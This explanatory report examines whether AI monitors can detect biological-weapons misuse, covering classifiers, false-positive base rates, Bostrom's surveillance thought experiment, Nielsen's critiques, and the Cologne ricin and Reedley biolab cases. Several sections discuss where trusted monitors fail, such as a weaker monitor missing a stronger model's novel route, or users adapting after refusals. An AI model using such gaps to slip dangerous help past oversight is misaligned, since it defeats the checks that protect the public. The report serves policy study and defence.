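# Whether AI monitoring can detect attempts to misuse biology

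## What a monitor looks for and where it could see an attempt

General-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about biology, help plan experiments and interpret the results. Researchers use them in work on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. The same abilities could help someone make a microorganism, virus or toxin that harms people, animals or plants. The companies that run these models therefore use other AI systems to read the conversations and flag those that look dangerous. Outside these conversations, DNA manufacturers check their orders, regulators inspect some laboratories and health agencies watch for outbreaks.

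If an AI model could help someone make such an agent, whether another AI would notice in time for people to act depends partly on how good the monitoring system is, and perhaps more on how visible the attempt is. Someone who needs a rare pathogen or custom DNA has to deal with people who check such requests, while someone who needed only ordinary materials with common household or commercial uses could buy them from shops, which are unlikely to check. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how visible preparations for such attacks are, how long they take, and whether anyone can distinguish them from behaviour that should stay legal.

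### The vocabulary of detection

Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, the property of knowledge, tools or materials that serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Botulinum toxin, for example, is among the most poisonous substances in nature, but doctors inject it to treat muscle spasms and chronic migraine. A neurologist, a pharmacy student and a would-be poisoner could all ask an AI model the same question about how it acts on nerves. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), uses a narrower term, dual-use research of concern, for peaceful research that someone could easily misapply with little or no modification. WHO warned in its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work has such potential, and an outsider who reads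 a few of their messages has less information than they do.

A monitor is a system, usually an AI model, that checks how another AI system is used or what it produces, and flags what looks dangerous. A trusted monitor is one that its operators are confident will behave well, often because it is weaker than the system it watches. However, a weaker model may also understand less of the biology it is checking.

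Many monitors are classifiers, models that developers train to sort text into categories, here permitted and dangerous biology. Such a classifier typically gives each text a probability score, according to the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The operator decides how high a score must be to raise an alert. The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags, so a monitor that flags 90 of 100 dangerous conversations has a detection rate of 90%. A false positive is a harmless case that the monitor flags. If the operator lowers the required score, the detection rate rises, and the number of false positives usually does too.

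The detection rate is hard to measure outside a test. Testers can write 100 dangerous conversations and count the alerts, but nobody has a list of the dangerous conversations that a monitor missed in actual use. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous, also matters. When almost every user is harmless, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

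Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available sources, such as a search engine or a library. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses the word more loosely, for the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. The comparison with other sources matters because a model can repeat a textbook correctly and still give no uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

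### Five places where an attempt could show

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) arranges safeguards by the steps a person would take to create a biological threat with AI's help. Those steps give five places where an attempt might become visible, each watched by different people: the conversation with an AI model, the purchase of materials, the order for synthetic DNA, the laboratory and the outbreak.

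The model's developer monitors the conversation and can log the questions, the answers and the model's use of other software. It can also review one account's behaviour over weeks as well as single messages. It cannot see what the user does afterwards, such as whether someone who asks about a toxin then goes to a lecture, a hospital ward or a garage. Nor can it see conversations with a rival company's model, or with an open-weight model, which people can download and run without its developer's involvement.

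Specialised AI tools that predict or design proteins and genomes work on biological sequences and do not converse with users. Chan and colleagues point out that such models have no notion of intent and cannot refuse a request. When the Forum drew up its taxonomy in July 2025, automated monitoring was common for language models but still theoretical for these tools.

Sellers, payment companies and customs officers can see purchases. Firms that sell specialised equipment can verify their customers, and governments restrict the export of certain pathogens, toxins and machines, though these controls cover only goods that cross a border. These checks start from a list of unusual items. A purchase of ordinary materials would look like thousands of others made that day, and the seller would not know about any conversation that came before it.

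An order for synthetic DNA is far more distinctive. Manufacturers build DNA to match a sequence that the customer sends, and synthesis screening means checking the order and the customer before filling it. The checks look for sequences of concern, which screening rules treat as potentially hazardous. Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes the order as the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". Edward You represented the FBI when US officials drew up the first screening guidance for DNA companies, published in 2010. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he says the officials wanted to know what people were ordering and with what intent. They had more expertise on the first question, built lists and screens for it, and did much less about the second. A DNA company also cannot follow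 its product after delivery, and it would not see an attempt that involved no synthetic DNA.

Colleagues, safety officers and inspectors can see laboratory work directly, but how closely they look depends on the place and the organism. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes US oversight as a mixture of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance. No single federal law covers the field, and enforceable penalties exist only under the Federal Select Agent Program, which applies to certain agents and toxins. Inspectors can visit only the laboratories they know about. The Forum also worries about people who already have legitimate access to those laboratories, because vetting may not reliably predict their later intentions.

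Hospitals and public health agencies would see the outbreak. Wastewater and air sampling can supplement doctors' reports, and Harvard's Belfer Center has published a call for upgrading both kinds of sampling across the United States, including in rural areas. This surveillance can save many lives by speeding up the response, but it begins to work only after a pathogen has been released, and detecting the pathogen does not by itself show whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate.

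An obvious remedy is to combine the warning signs, as RAND, a US policy research institute, argued in an August 2026 report. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the report's analysts think that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies each see only noise, and that pooling the signs could expose a pattern. The idea is most convincing when at least one sign is odd in itself, such as an order for a sequence of concern. It is weaker when all the signs are ordinary, because plenty of harmless people also ask about toxins and buy common goods, and the pooled data would include them too. The Forum also lists privacy, commercial secrecy, legal limits and the difficulty of building trust between companies and governments as obstacles to sharing.

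### Finding a capability, finding a user, stopping a person

People often talk about "detecting AI misuse" as one job. It is at least three, and success at one says little about the others.

Testers can find out whether a model has a dangerous capability before anyone misuses it. They give the model questions or tasks, usually before release, and compare its results with those of human experts. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of specialised questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8% on it, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. They add that such a score does not show that a model can carry out an experiment from start to finish.

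SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers trained or equipped them to refuse risky biology tasks. Testers therefore have to work out whether a low-scoring model is refusing to answer or is unable to. Testing a model by itself may also miss some abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step work on its own, and a specialised biological tool may together have abilities that neither shows when tested alone.

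Biology also lacks an agreed line at which a capability becomes dangerous. SecureBio contrasts it with computer security, where a model can find and exploit a software flaw without any physical work. When Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos model could do this, it gave selected companies and government agencies early access so they could repair their systems first. Harm in biology requires materials, equipment and physical work, so SecureBio expects danger to increase gradually, along a spectrum of uplift. In August 2026, Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology but that its capabilities were advancing very fast.

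After a model is released, a monitor tries to find people who are using its capabilities to misuse biology. The evidence is what a user writes and how the model responds, and the hard part is telling that user from the many others with good reasons to ask similar things. Even a perfect test of the model's capabilities would not help with this. An absence of alerts also doesn't prove that a model is harmless, since the monitor may be missing cases or nobody may be trying to misuse it. Chan and colleagues point out that logs are only as useful as the processes that examine them.

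A developer that detects an attempt has limited ways to stop the person. It can refuse an answer or close an account. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, ABC News reported. Such steps end only the help from that company's model. The person keeps whatever they have already learned or bought, and only police, regulators or an employer can act on that.

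The Forum observes that outright refusal may push malicious users to change their approach, which would make misuse less visible. This is one reason to treat monitoring as a possible substitute for refusal in some cases, as well as a complement to it. But letting a suspicious conversation continue in order to learn more is also risky, and the Forum leaves the choice to further research. Who is making the attempt also matters. According to ScholarPeer's summary, the RAND analysts think that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual with little training, but that a state programme will mostly get past such barriers and other governments have to deter it.

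### Monitoring as one safeguard among several

The Forum's taxonomy sorts safeguards against biological misuse by what they do. Monitors belong to one of its five groups.

| Function | What it involves | Example in biology | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Developers keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, or try to remove it after training | Filtering texts about weaponisation out of the training data | The same knowledge can help with vaccines and the study of disease |
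| Behavioural alignment | Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests | The model refuses to help with a bioweapon | Developers have to translate human values into training objectives |
| Detection and intervention | Automated systems and staff watch how people use the model | A classifier scores questions and answers | False positives block legitimate science, and watching users over time raises privacy concerns |
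| Access control | Developers decide who can use which abilities | Verified researchers receive a new model first | Identity checks add friction and may exclude legitimate anonymous users |
| Supporting ecosystem mitigations | Developers give information and tools to defenders elsewhere | AI companies help DNA manufacturers improve their screening | Companies and governments must trust one another with sensitive information |

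The taxonomy also sorts safeguards by where they act. Model-level measures change the model itself. System-level measures, which include monitors, add checks around the model while the company runs it. Societal measures, such as DNA screening, act outside the AI system. Because a monitor is separate from the model, a company can improve the monitor without retraining the model, but someone who downloads the model can run it without the monitor.

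As of July 2025, every Forum member's published safety framework mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs. Only some mentioned longer-term monitoring of accounts, and the Forum still classed identity checks on users as experimental or proposed. It did not rank the safeguards by effectiveness, which it called an active area of research.

Published accounts leave out technical detail because it could help an attacker. RAND uses the term "information hazards" for scientifically valuable findings that could be misused to cause serious harm, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* releases material only after expert review. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) discuss DNA orders in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor cannot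 easily tell which companies might let an order through.

The Forum's case for combining several safeguards depends on the safeguards failing independently. Suppose two safeguards each miss one attempt in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one attempt in a hundred gets past both, but if both miss the same attempts, one in ten still gets through and the second safeguard adds nothing. Whether the safeguards check different things therefore matters more than how many there are, which is a reason to check physical goods as well as text.

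If an attempt used ordinary materials, DNA screening and export controls would have little or nothing to examine, and more of the burden would fall on the safeguards around the AI model. The Forum expects those safeguards to weaken too, because capable models become cheaper to build and other developers may release equally capable ones without protection. It proposes relying more on societal measures, but several of those measures are least useful against an attempt with ordinary materials.

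## A thought experiment about mass destruction from ordinary materials

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if an attacker needed nothing scarce to cause mass destruction. His main example is an imaginary nuclear weapon, but the reasoning applies to any weapon people could make from things they already have at home.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck more than to careful policy.

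He counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. He then imagines a different history in which the physicist Leo Szilard realises in the 1930s that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way, would make a nuclear bomb.

Szilard wants to keep this secret, but few physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. The US government could try to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, but Bostrom expects that some of the banned physicists would guess the reason and that scientists abroad would find the answer anyway. Confiscating the ingredients would work little better, because no modern society can do without metal, pieces of old glass would lie around long after a ban, and some people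 would hide their batteries. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, many cities are lost and governments keep control through paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. In the pessimistic scenario, law and order break down entirely.

Nobody has publicly described a real recipe of this kind, in physics or in biology. The glass, metal and battery do not work. Police have investigated plots that involved goods on open sale, but nothing on this scale. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written several essays about Bostrom's argument, uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap and immensely destructive technologies that governments could hardly control. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, wrote that "we don't yet know of any". (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task.)

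Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In its exact form, it holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features of the present world:

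- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

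Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. A weapon could reach that threshold by being very easy to make or by being very destructive. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, no single person would destroy civilisation, but hundreds of people acting separately might each destroy a city. Bostrom also imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive if it were a small nuclear bomb, but one successful group would be enough to cause devastation if it were a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release.

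### A camera around every neck

Bostrom considers several ways to stop such a weapon and finds most of them inadequate. Censorship might delay the spread of the idea, but others could rediscover it. Controls on materials do not help when the materials are already everywhere. Punishment deters most people, but some members of the apocalyptic residual would not care about getting caught. More risk assessment helps only if it leads someone to take another measure.

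The remaining option is to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an attack. Bostrom writes that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general ability to handle weapons that individuals could make from readily available materials. The system would have to cover every country, since one state that refused to watch its citizens would leave all the others exposed. He therefore pairs surveillance with much stronger global governance.

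Bostrom describes what an intensive version might look like and calls it the High-tech Panopticon, after the prison design in which a guard can see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places where other sensors can see them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names on purpose.

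He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, the whole world could have it for less than 1% of world GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the cost might fall to $140 as cameras, storage and AI analysis get cheaper, but he doesn't estimate what the system would have cost when he wrote. He adds that at this price it would plausibly save money overall, because it would also help ordinary police work.

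AI companies already use a much smaller version of this arrangement, in which software reads everything and people review what it flags. Bostrom's system differs mainly in that the freedom tag would monitor people's physical actions as well as their words, even at home.

A system like this would also take many years to build, but someone might misuse a newly published discovery within hours or days. Governments might therefore have to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", meaning a system that someone could use for oppression just by switching it on.

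### Three questions about ordinary materials

In Bostrom's account, whether surveillance would work depends on how long the weapon takes to make, how visible the work is, and how closely it resembles legal behaviour.

The time available to detect an attempt may depend little on the materials. Someone who buys common goods avoids the delay of finding a specialised supplier, but the work itself could still be slow. Bostrom's team of five would have to meet, talk and perhaps start again several times over the year, which would give monitors a year to notice. In his easiest case, somebody makes a weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and a company that reviews its users' accounts weekly would find out too late.

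Ordinary materials make an attempt much harder to detect, because the purchases do not stand out and the work could happen in a private home. If the person needed help from an AI model, that conversation might be the most revealing evidence, but someone who already knew what to do would not need to have one.

The hardest question is how to distinguish an attempt from legal behaviour. When every input is common, purchases reveal little, and the watcher has to infer intent from what people write, plan or have done before. An unusual combination of common goods could also be a clue, since many people own glass, metal and batteries but few would happen to arrange them in the one way that makes a weapon. However, only a watcher who knows that arrangement would notice it. Governments could circulate a list of suspicious combinations to shops and AI companies, but they would face the same dilemma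 as Szilard, because anyone who obtained the list would know what to buy.

The base rate is also very low. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. One in a million is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor flags 99% of them and wrongly flags one harmless person in a thousand. It would flag about 7,900 dangerous people and 8 million harmless ones, or about a thousand false positives for each correct alert.

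Bostrom guesses that after a few major cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Even to meet that ratio, the monitor in this example could wrongly flag only about one in ten thousand harmless people. Human officers could clear many of the false alarms by asking people what they were doing. But a plotter using ordinary materials would probably have an everyday explanation ready, so the officers might clear plotters too.

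### When the monitor does not understand what it reads

All of this assumes that the watcher can recognise a dangerous act. An AI company can't assume that when it uses a trusted monitor to check the work of a much stronger model. Developers can train the monitor on examples of known dangers, but they have no examples of dangers that nobody has discovered. If the stronger model worked out a new route from common materials to a harmful agent, the monitor might read every step without detecting the danger.

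Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, illustrates this kind of ignorance with an imaginary planet. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and grains of magnesium cover the ground like sand. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and have no reason to fear one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to start the reaction could set the landscape alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example still shows how a planet's most common material could be dangerous. Until somebody understood the reaction, the danger would seem absurd, and no safety inspector would list the material as a hazard.

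Human experts have missed real dangers too. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recounts that its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they thought one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would be inert. A monitor examining a stronger model's design is in a worse position than these outstanding scientists, who were examining their own.

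The gap does not always prevent detection. A monitor can flag a user's stated wish to kill people without understanding the route they propose. Recognising a danger can also be easier than discovering it, so a model that could not have invented a weapon may still identify it as dangerous from a plain description of what it does. The monitor is most likely to fail when the user hides their purpose and the text does not state the effect. In biology, even experts often have to run an experiment to find out whether a new idea works, so it may be impossible to tell from the text alone.

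The monitor could deal with the gap by flagging whatever it can't explain. This might catch a new danger, but original research is also hard to explain, so the false positives would fall mainly on scientists doing the most unusual work. Few people would be qualified to review the flagged material. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests showing suspicious video, with identities hidden, to 100 random citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least 10 think it deserves investigation. That might work for video of a man carrying a rifle, but random citizens would probably have little idea what to make of an unfamiliar experiment.

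The company could also ask the stronger model to explain its work in terms that the monitor can follow. If the model is honest and the user is the danger, the model may be the best available source, because it understands what it has produced. If the company does not trust the model, it has the same reason to doubt the explanation. A second copy of the model could check the explanation, but it might share the first copy's faults. A good explanation of a dangerous route would also be dangerous itself, and the company would now have it in its logs.

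A third approach is to leave certain knowledge out of a model or keep the model from the public, so that the monitor has less to catch. But developers can remove only what they already know to be dangerous, and on Nielsen's planet, removing the dangerous knowledge would have meant removing ordinary chemistry. Nielsen also expects many organisations to build less restricted models whatever the most careful developers do, because the commercial and military reasons for doing so are strong.

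In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as nearly random. He argues that technologies depend on one another in ways that researchers could map, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. With a good enough map, he writes, people could identify catastrophic technologies in advance and avoid developing them. He accepts that critics may think the task too complex, but answers that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before someone did them.

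The map would let monitors look for more than known dangers. But its makers would face a severe form of Szilard's dilemma, because an accurate map of undiscovered weapons would be one of the most dangerous documents in the world. It would probably have to stay with a small group, so most of the people running monitors could not see it.

### Nielsen's safe matches

Many AI companies try to align their models, so that they do what their developers and users intend and refuse requests that could cause serious harm. Nielsen doubts that this is enough. A developer who wants a model to understand the world as deeply as possible has a clear target, because the model's claims can be checked against reality. But making a model safe requires deciding which truths are too dangerous to share, and armies, open-source groups and companies would all draw that line in different places. Even if one company's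 model refuses to help, Nielsen expects somebody else to build one that will.

In *Which Future?* Nielsen compares an aligned AI system to a "safe" match. Societies dealt with fire by changing building materials, writing fire codes, installing alarms and paying for fire brigades, not by designing matches that can't burn houses. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He thinks dangerous technology calls for the same approach, with most of the effort going into making the world outside the AI system safer.

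The comparison is most persuasive when many people have a powerful model, just as anyone can buy matches. It is less persuasive while only a few companies have the strongest models, because their refusals can delay a danger. Nielsen grants that alignment may bring a brief delay. Bostrom points out that even a month's delay can matter if a technology carries a substantial risk every month until defences are ready. A monitor that delays misuse by a few months could therefore be worth having even if it is certain to fail eventually.

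Nielsen sees surveillance as important to safety in aviation, nuclear power and biology. In his 2023 notes he asks whether people could design a "provably beneficial" kind that would detect catastrophic threats and leave everyone at least as free as they are today. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged that designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements, since most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, faced no competition and rarely divided the work among people with different motives.

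Cryptography offers some of the tools. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, and Nielsen mentions its use in checking DNA orders. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, which could help nuclear inspectors confirm what they need to without learning a weapon's design. Bostrom has a related idea, structured transparency, in which several independent parties must agree before anyone can use the system, and each decision-maker sees only the information they need.

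By 2026, Nielsen's answer to whether surveillance could protect people without a trusted authority was "Not with current understanding", though he still thought the idea promising. Better privacy would solve only part of the problem for ordinary materials. Encryption can hide innocent people's data from the watcher, but somebody still has to decide what counts as suspicious. If every purchase is common and nobody knows which combination is dangerous, nobody can specify what an encrypted search should look for.

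### Who would do it, and who would do the watching

Perhaps the simplest objection is that hardly anyone wants to destroy civilisation. People with political aims usually want something left afterwards, and governments can negotiate with some of them. Far fewer people want destruction for its own sake, and they would also need the knowledge and patience to carry it out.

Nielsen answers with the history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise. After its leaders failed to win political power in 1990, they began trying to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes, and their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. This is good evidence that some capable people have such motives. But the cult fell far short of what it wanted, which is evidence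 that motive, money and scientists were not enough. Nielsen worries that advanced AI could supply the missing competence.

Bostrom replies with an estimate that even if a government persuaded half of the apocalyptic residual to change their minds, the risk from easily made weapons might fall by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing people a disaster would require. In the earlier example of 8,000 people, the number required could be anything from 1 to 8,000, and Bostrom treats each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) as about equally likely. There are nearly four such ranges. Cutting the group to 4,000 prevents only the disasters that require between 4,000 and 8,000 people, which is about a third of one range and so about 8% of the risk.

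This reasoning is sound if the weapon is as easy to make as Bostrom assumes. If making it takes rare skill, only the few people with both the skill and the motive pose the threat, and removing even some of them could matter a great deal. Bostrom accepts this for the early years of a technology, when only specialists can use it, and he suggests screening people who apply to work in certain laboratories.

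A more serious objection is that a government able to stop any attack could use the same surveillance to stop any protest. Bostrom acknowledges that his system could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He also claims that the system would pay for itself through ordinary police work, which gives governments a reason to use it for much more than preventing catastrophe.

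Even a well-run monitoring system could change how people behave. According to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kaminski and Witnov documented people who changed their behaviour because they believed surveillance was everywhere, whether or not anyone was watching them. Monitoring AI models could have the same effect on a small scale. A patient who suspects that a company records every question about toxins may decide not to ask about a medicine that contains one, and the company would never learn that its monitor had deterred them.

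Ćirković adds that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she comes to despise humanity so much that she invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. If so, more surveillance could lead to more radicals, and governments would respond with still more surveillance. He recommends deradicalising people and limiting totalitarian movements. A novel is weak evidence for this, and he says the subject needs more research, but the possibility matters because Bostrom's case depends on surveillance reducing the danger overall.

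Critics also argue that defensive technology could protect people with less intrusion than monitoring. Better vaccines, protective equipment and air filtration would not require anyone to infer intent or recognise a new recipe. A filter that removes a pathogen from the air works the same way whether the attacker used rare materials or common ones. Nielsen speculates about wearable devices that would detect biological threats and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time, and about buildings designed to keep pathogens out. He notes, slightly tongue in cheek, that high-containment laboratory space costs within a small multiple of San Francisco property, with both at very roughly $1,000 a square foot.

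For an attack with ordinary materials, spending on defences seems a better use of money than trying to interpret everyone's purchases. Its main weakness is that defences can be slow to put in place. Nielsen warns that they often require changes across society, which happen much more slowly than discoveries, and that starting a fire is much easier than defending against one. Bostrom also favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but he thinks that for some weapons an adequate defence may never exist.

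It isn't quite fair to call Bostrom an advocate of mass surveillance, as some critics do. He calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He says that his argument gives one reason for stronger surveillance, that other considerations could outweigh it, and that he has not tried to decide whether they do. Ćirković, who disagrees with him about policy, defends him on this point and reads him as proposing measures in proportion to the threat. But Bostrom also argues that some vulnerabilities would make a mass surveillance system necessary, and that governments might have to build it before they knew whether they needed it.

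Bostrom's near-term suggestions are much milder. They include background checks for staff in some laboratories, better tracking of key materials and equipment, stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers, and limiting made-to-order DNA production to a few closely monitored companies. He warns that these measures would protect against only some of the possible dangers, and they would mostly fail to stop a weapon made at home from ordinary materials.

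## Two physical cases: a ricin plot in Cologne and unlicensed laboratories in the United States

Police have only occasionally caught people making biological weapons from goods that anyone can buy, so there is little evidence about how such attempts come to light. In one of the clearest cases, German police stopped a plot in Cologne in 2018 to use ricin, a deadly toxin. US investigators have reported no weapon at the unlicensed laboratories that officials found in Reedley, California, and in Las Vegas, but both sites held biological samples and common laboratory equipment. Officials found each site only because someone with no role in biosecurity noticed something odd.

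### An online order in Cologne

Sief Allah H., an Islamic State supporter, moved from Tunisia to Germany in 2016 and worked as a postman. Police arrested him in June 2018. According to DW's *10 years for IS ricin attack plan* (2020), a Düsseldorf court heard that he and his German wife had stored toxins and bomb components in their Cologne flat.

He had ordered his materials online. According to Arab News' *Tunisian handed 10 years for ricin bomb plot in Germany* (2020), the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) noticed one large order for a legal product, and its tip-off led to the couple's arrest. In March 2020 the court convicted him of making a biological weapon and preparing a serious act of political violence, and sentenced him to 10 years in prison. The judge said the couple "wanted to create a climate of fear and uncertainty", The Local reported. His wife, whom the court tried separately,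 denied plotting with him, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Wife of Tunisian Convicted of Ricin Bomb Plot Denies Helping Him*. The court convicted her in June 2020 and sentenced her to eight years.

The Cologne case is the best example of a purchase exposing a biological plot, but it is weaker evidence for monitoring purchases than it first appears. The alert came in time to prevent an attack but too late to stop the postman from making ricin. It is also unclear how the CIA learned of his purchases. If it was scanning online sales in general, the case supports doing so. If it was already watching him or his contacts, the order mainly confirmed a suspicion, and software with access only to the order would have had less evidence of a plot.

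### A garden hose and a house cleaner

Reedley is a farming town of about 26,000 people. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced the town's building code, saw a garden hose sticking out of a hole in the wall of a warehouse that had supposedly been vacant for over a decade. She knocked, and the people inside let her in. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation into the Reedley Biolab*, she found medical-grade freezers, about 1,000 genetically modified mice, and thousands of vials, some labelled with the names of pathogens such as HIV. The building had no licence for laboratory work.

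A court-ordered inspection had already uncovered part of this collection at the company's earlier site in nearby Fresno. The court ordered it after a customer who had bought COVID-19 tests from the company sued in mid-2022. The visitors found fridges with pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, according to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California. The company's founder, Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen, then moved the business to Reedley and changed its name.

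Harper reported the warehouse to the county and the FBI. Local officials told the House committee that the FBI closed its investigation about two months later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. Thousands of vials were still unidentified. Local officials obtained their own warrant and went back in March 2023. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later listed at least 20 infectious agents at the site, but it relied on the labels, and officials had the vials destroyed without testing them. A CDC official told Newsweek that the agency had no authority to investigate or seize samples on its own, which the committee disputes.

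Some of the company's property went to Las Vegas. Zhu had planned to open a laboratory there in 2023 but dropped the plan after the Reedley investigation. The Southern Nevada Counterterrorism Center's presentation *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026) dates the property's move into the garage of a Las Vegas house to late 2023. The house was a short-term rental whose guests could not use the garage.

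The equipment stayed there for about two years, until a house cleaner reported it in January 2026. The garage was normally locked, but she had once found it open and noticed a foul "hospital" smell, KTNV reported. She said that she and a colleague had become "deathly ill" in April 2025, about five days after going inside. According to the Nevada Commission on Homeland Security's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), her information reached the FBI through the code enforcement officer in Reedley, who said the items sounded like those in the warehouse. The FBI's Sacramento office passed the tip to Las Vegas. Investigators then checked the house's electricity records, which they had had no reason to examine before the cleaner's report, and found spikes consistent with laboratory equipment. Police and FBI agents searched the house on 31 January.

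The locked garage only partly excuses the gap of about three years between the discoveries. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the house belonged to a company whose officers included Zhu and his partner. In the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026), Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, says anyone searching records on Google could have made the connection. But the federal case against Zhu concerned fraudulent tests, and it was not clearly anyone's job to find out what else the companies owned. The Las Vegas investigators list "Lack of legislation / clear authority to regulate or investigate" among their main lessons. The Federal Select Agent Program leaves out many dangerous pathogens, according to the Office of Congressman Jim Costa's *Costa, Valadao Call for Passage of Public Health Lab Safety Legislation* (2026). Costa, who represents Reedley, has proposed a bill to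 widen federal oversight. The city of Fresno and Fresno County have already passed their own rules for private laboratories that handle infectious material.

### What investigators established

In May 2026 a jury found Zhu guilty on 12 counts of fraud and related offences, for selling more than a million faulty COVID tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Zieba told ABC30 that none of the convictions concerned the biological materials (*Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed*, 2026). Zhu's lawyers have asked for a new trial. As of late October, the court was due to sentence him on 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

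Prosecutors say the FDA, CDC and FBI traced the mice and pathogens to a failed attempt to make COVID tests, and that the mice and pathogens posed no risk to humans. The explanation about COVID tests is plausible, since companies that develop diagnostic tests need samples to test them on. But the agencies must have relied mainly on documents, labels and witnesses, because nobody analysed the vials. The House committee concluded that the risk to public health was unknown and would remain so.

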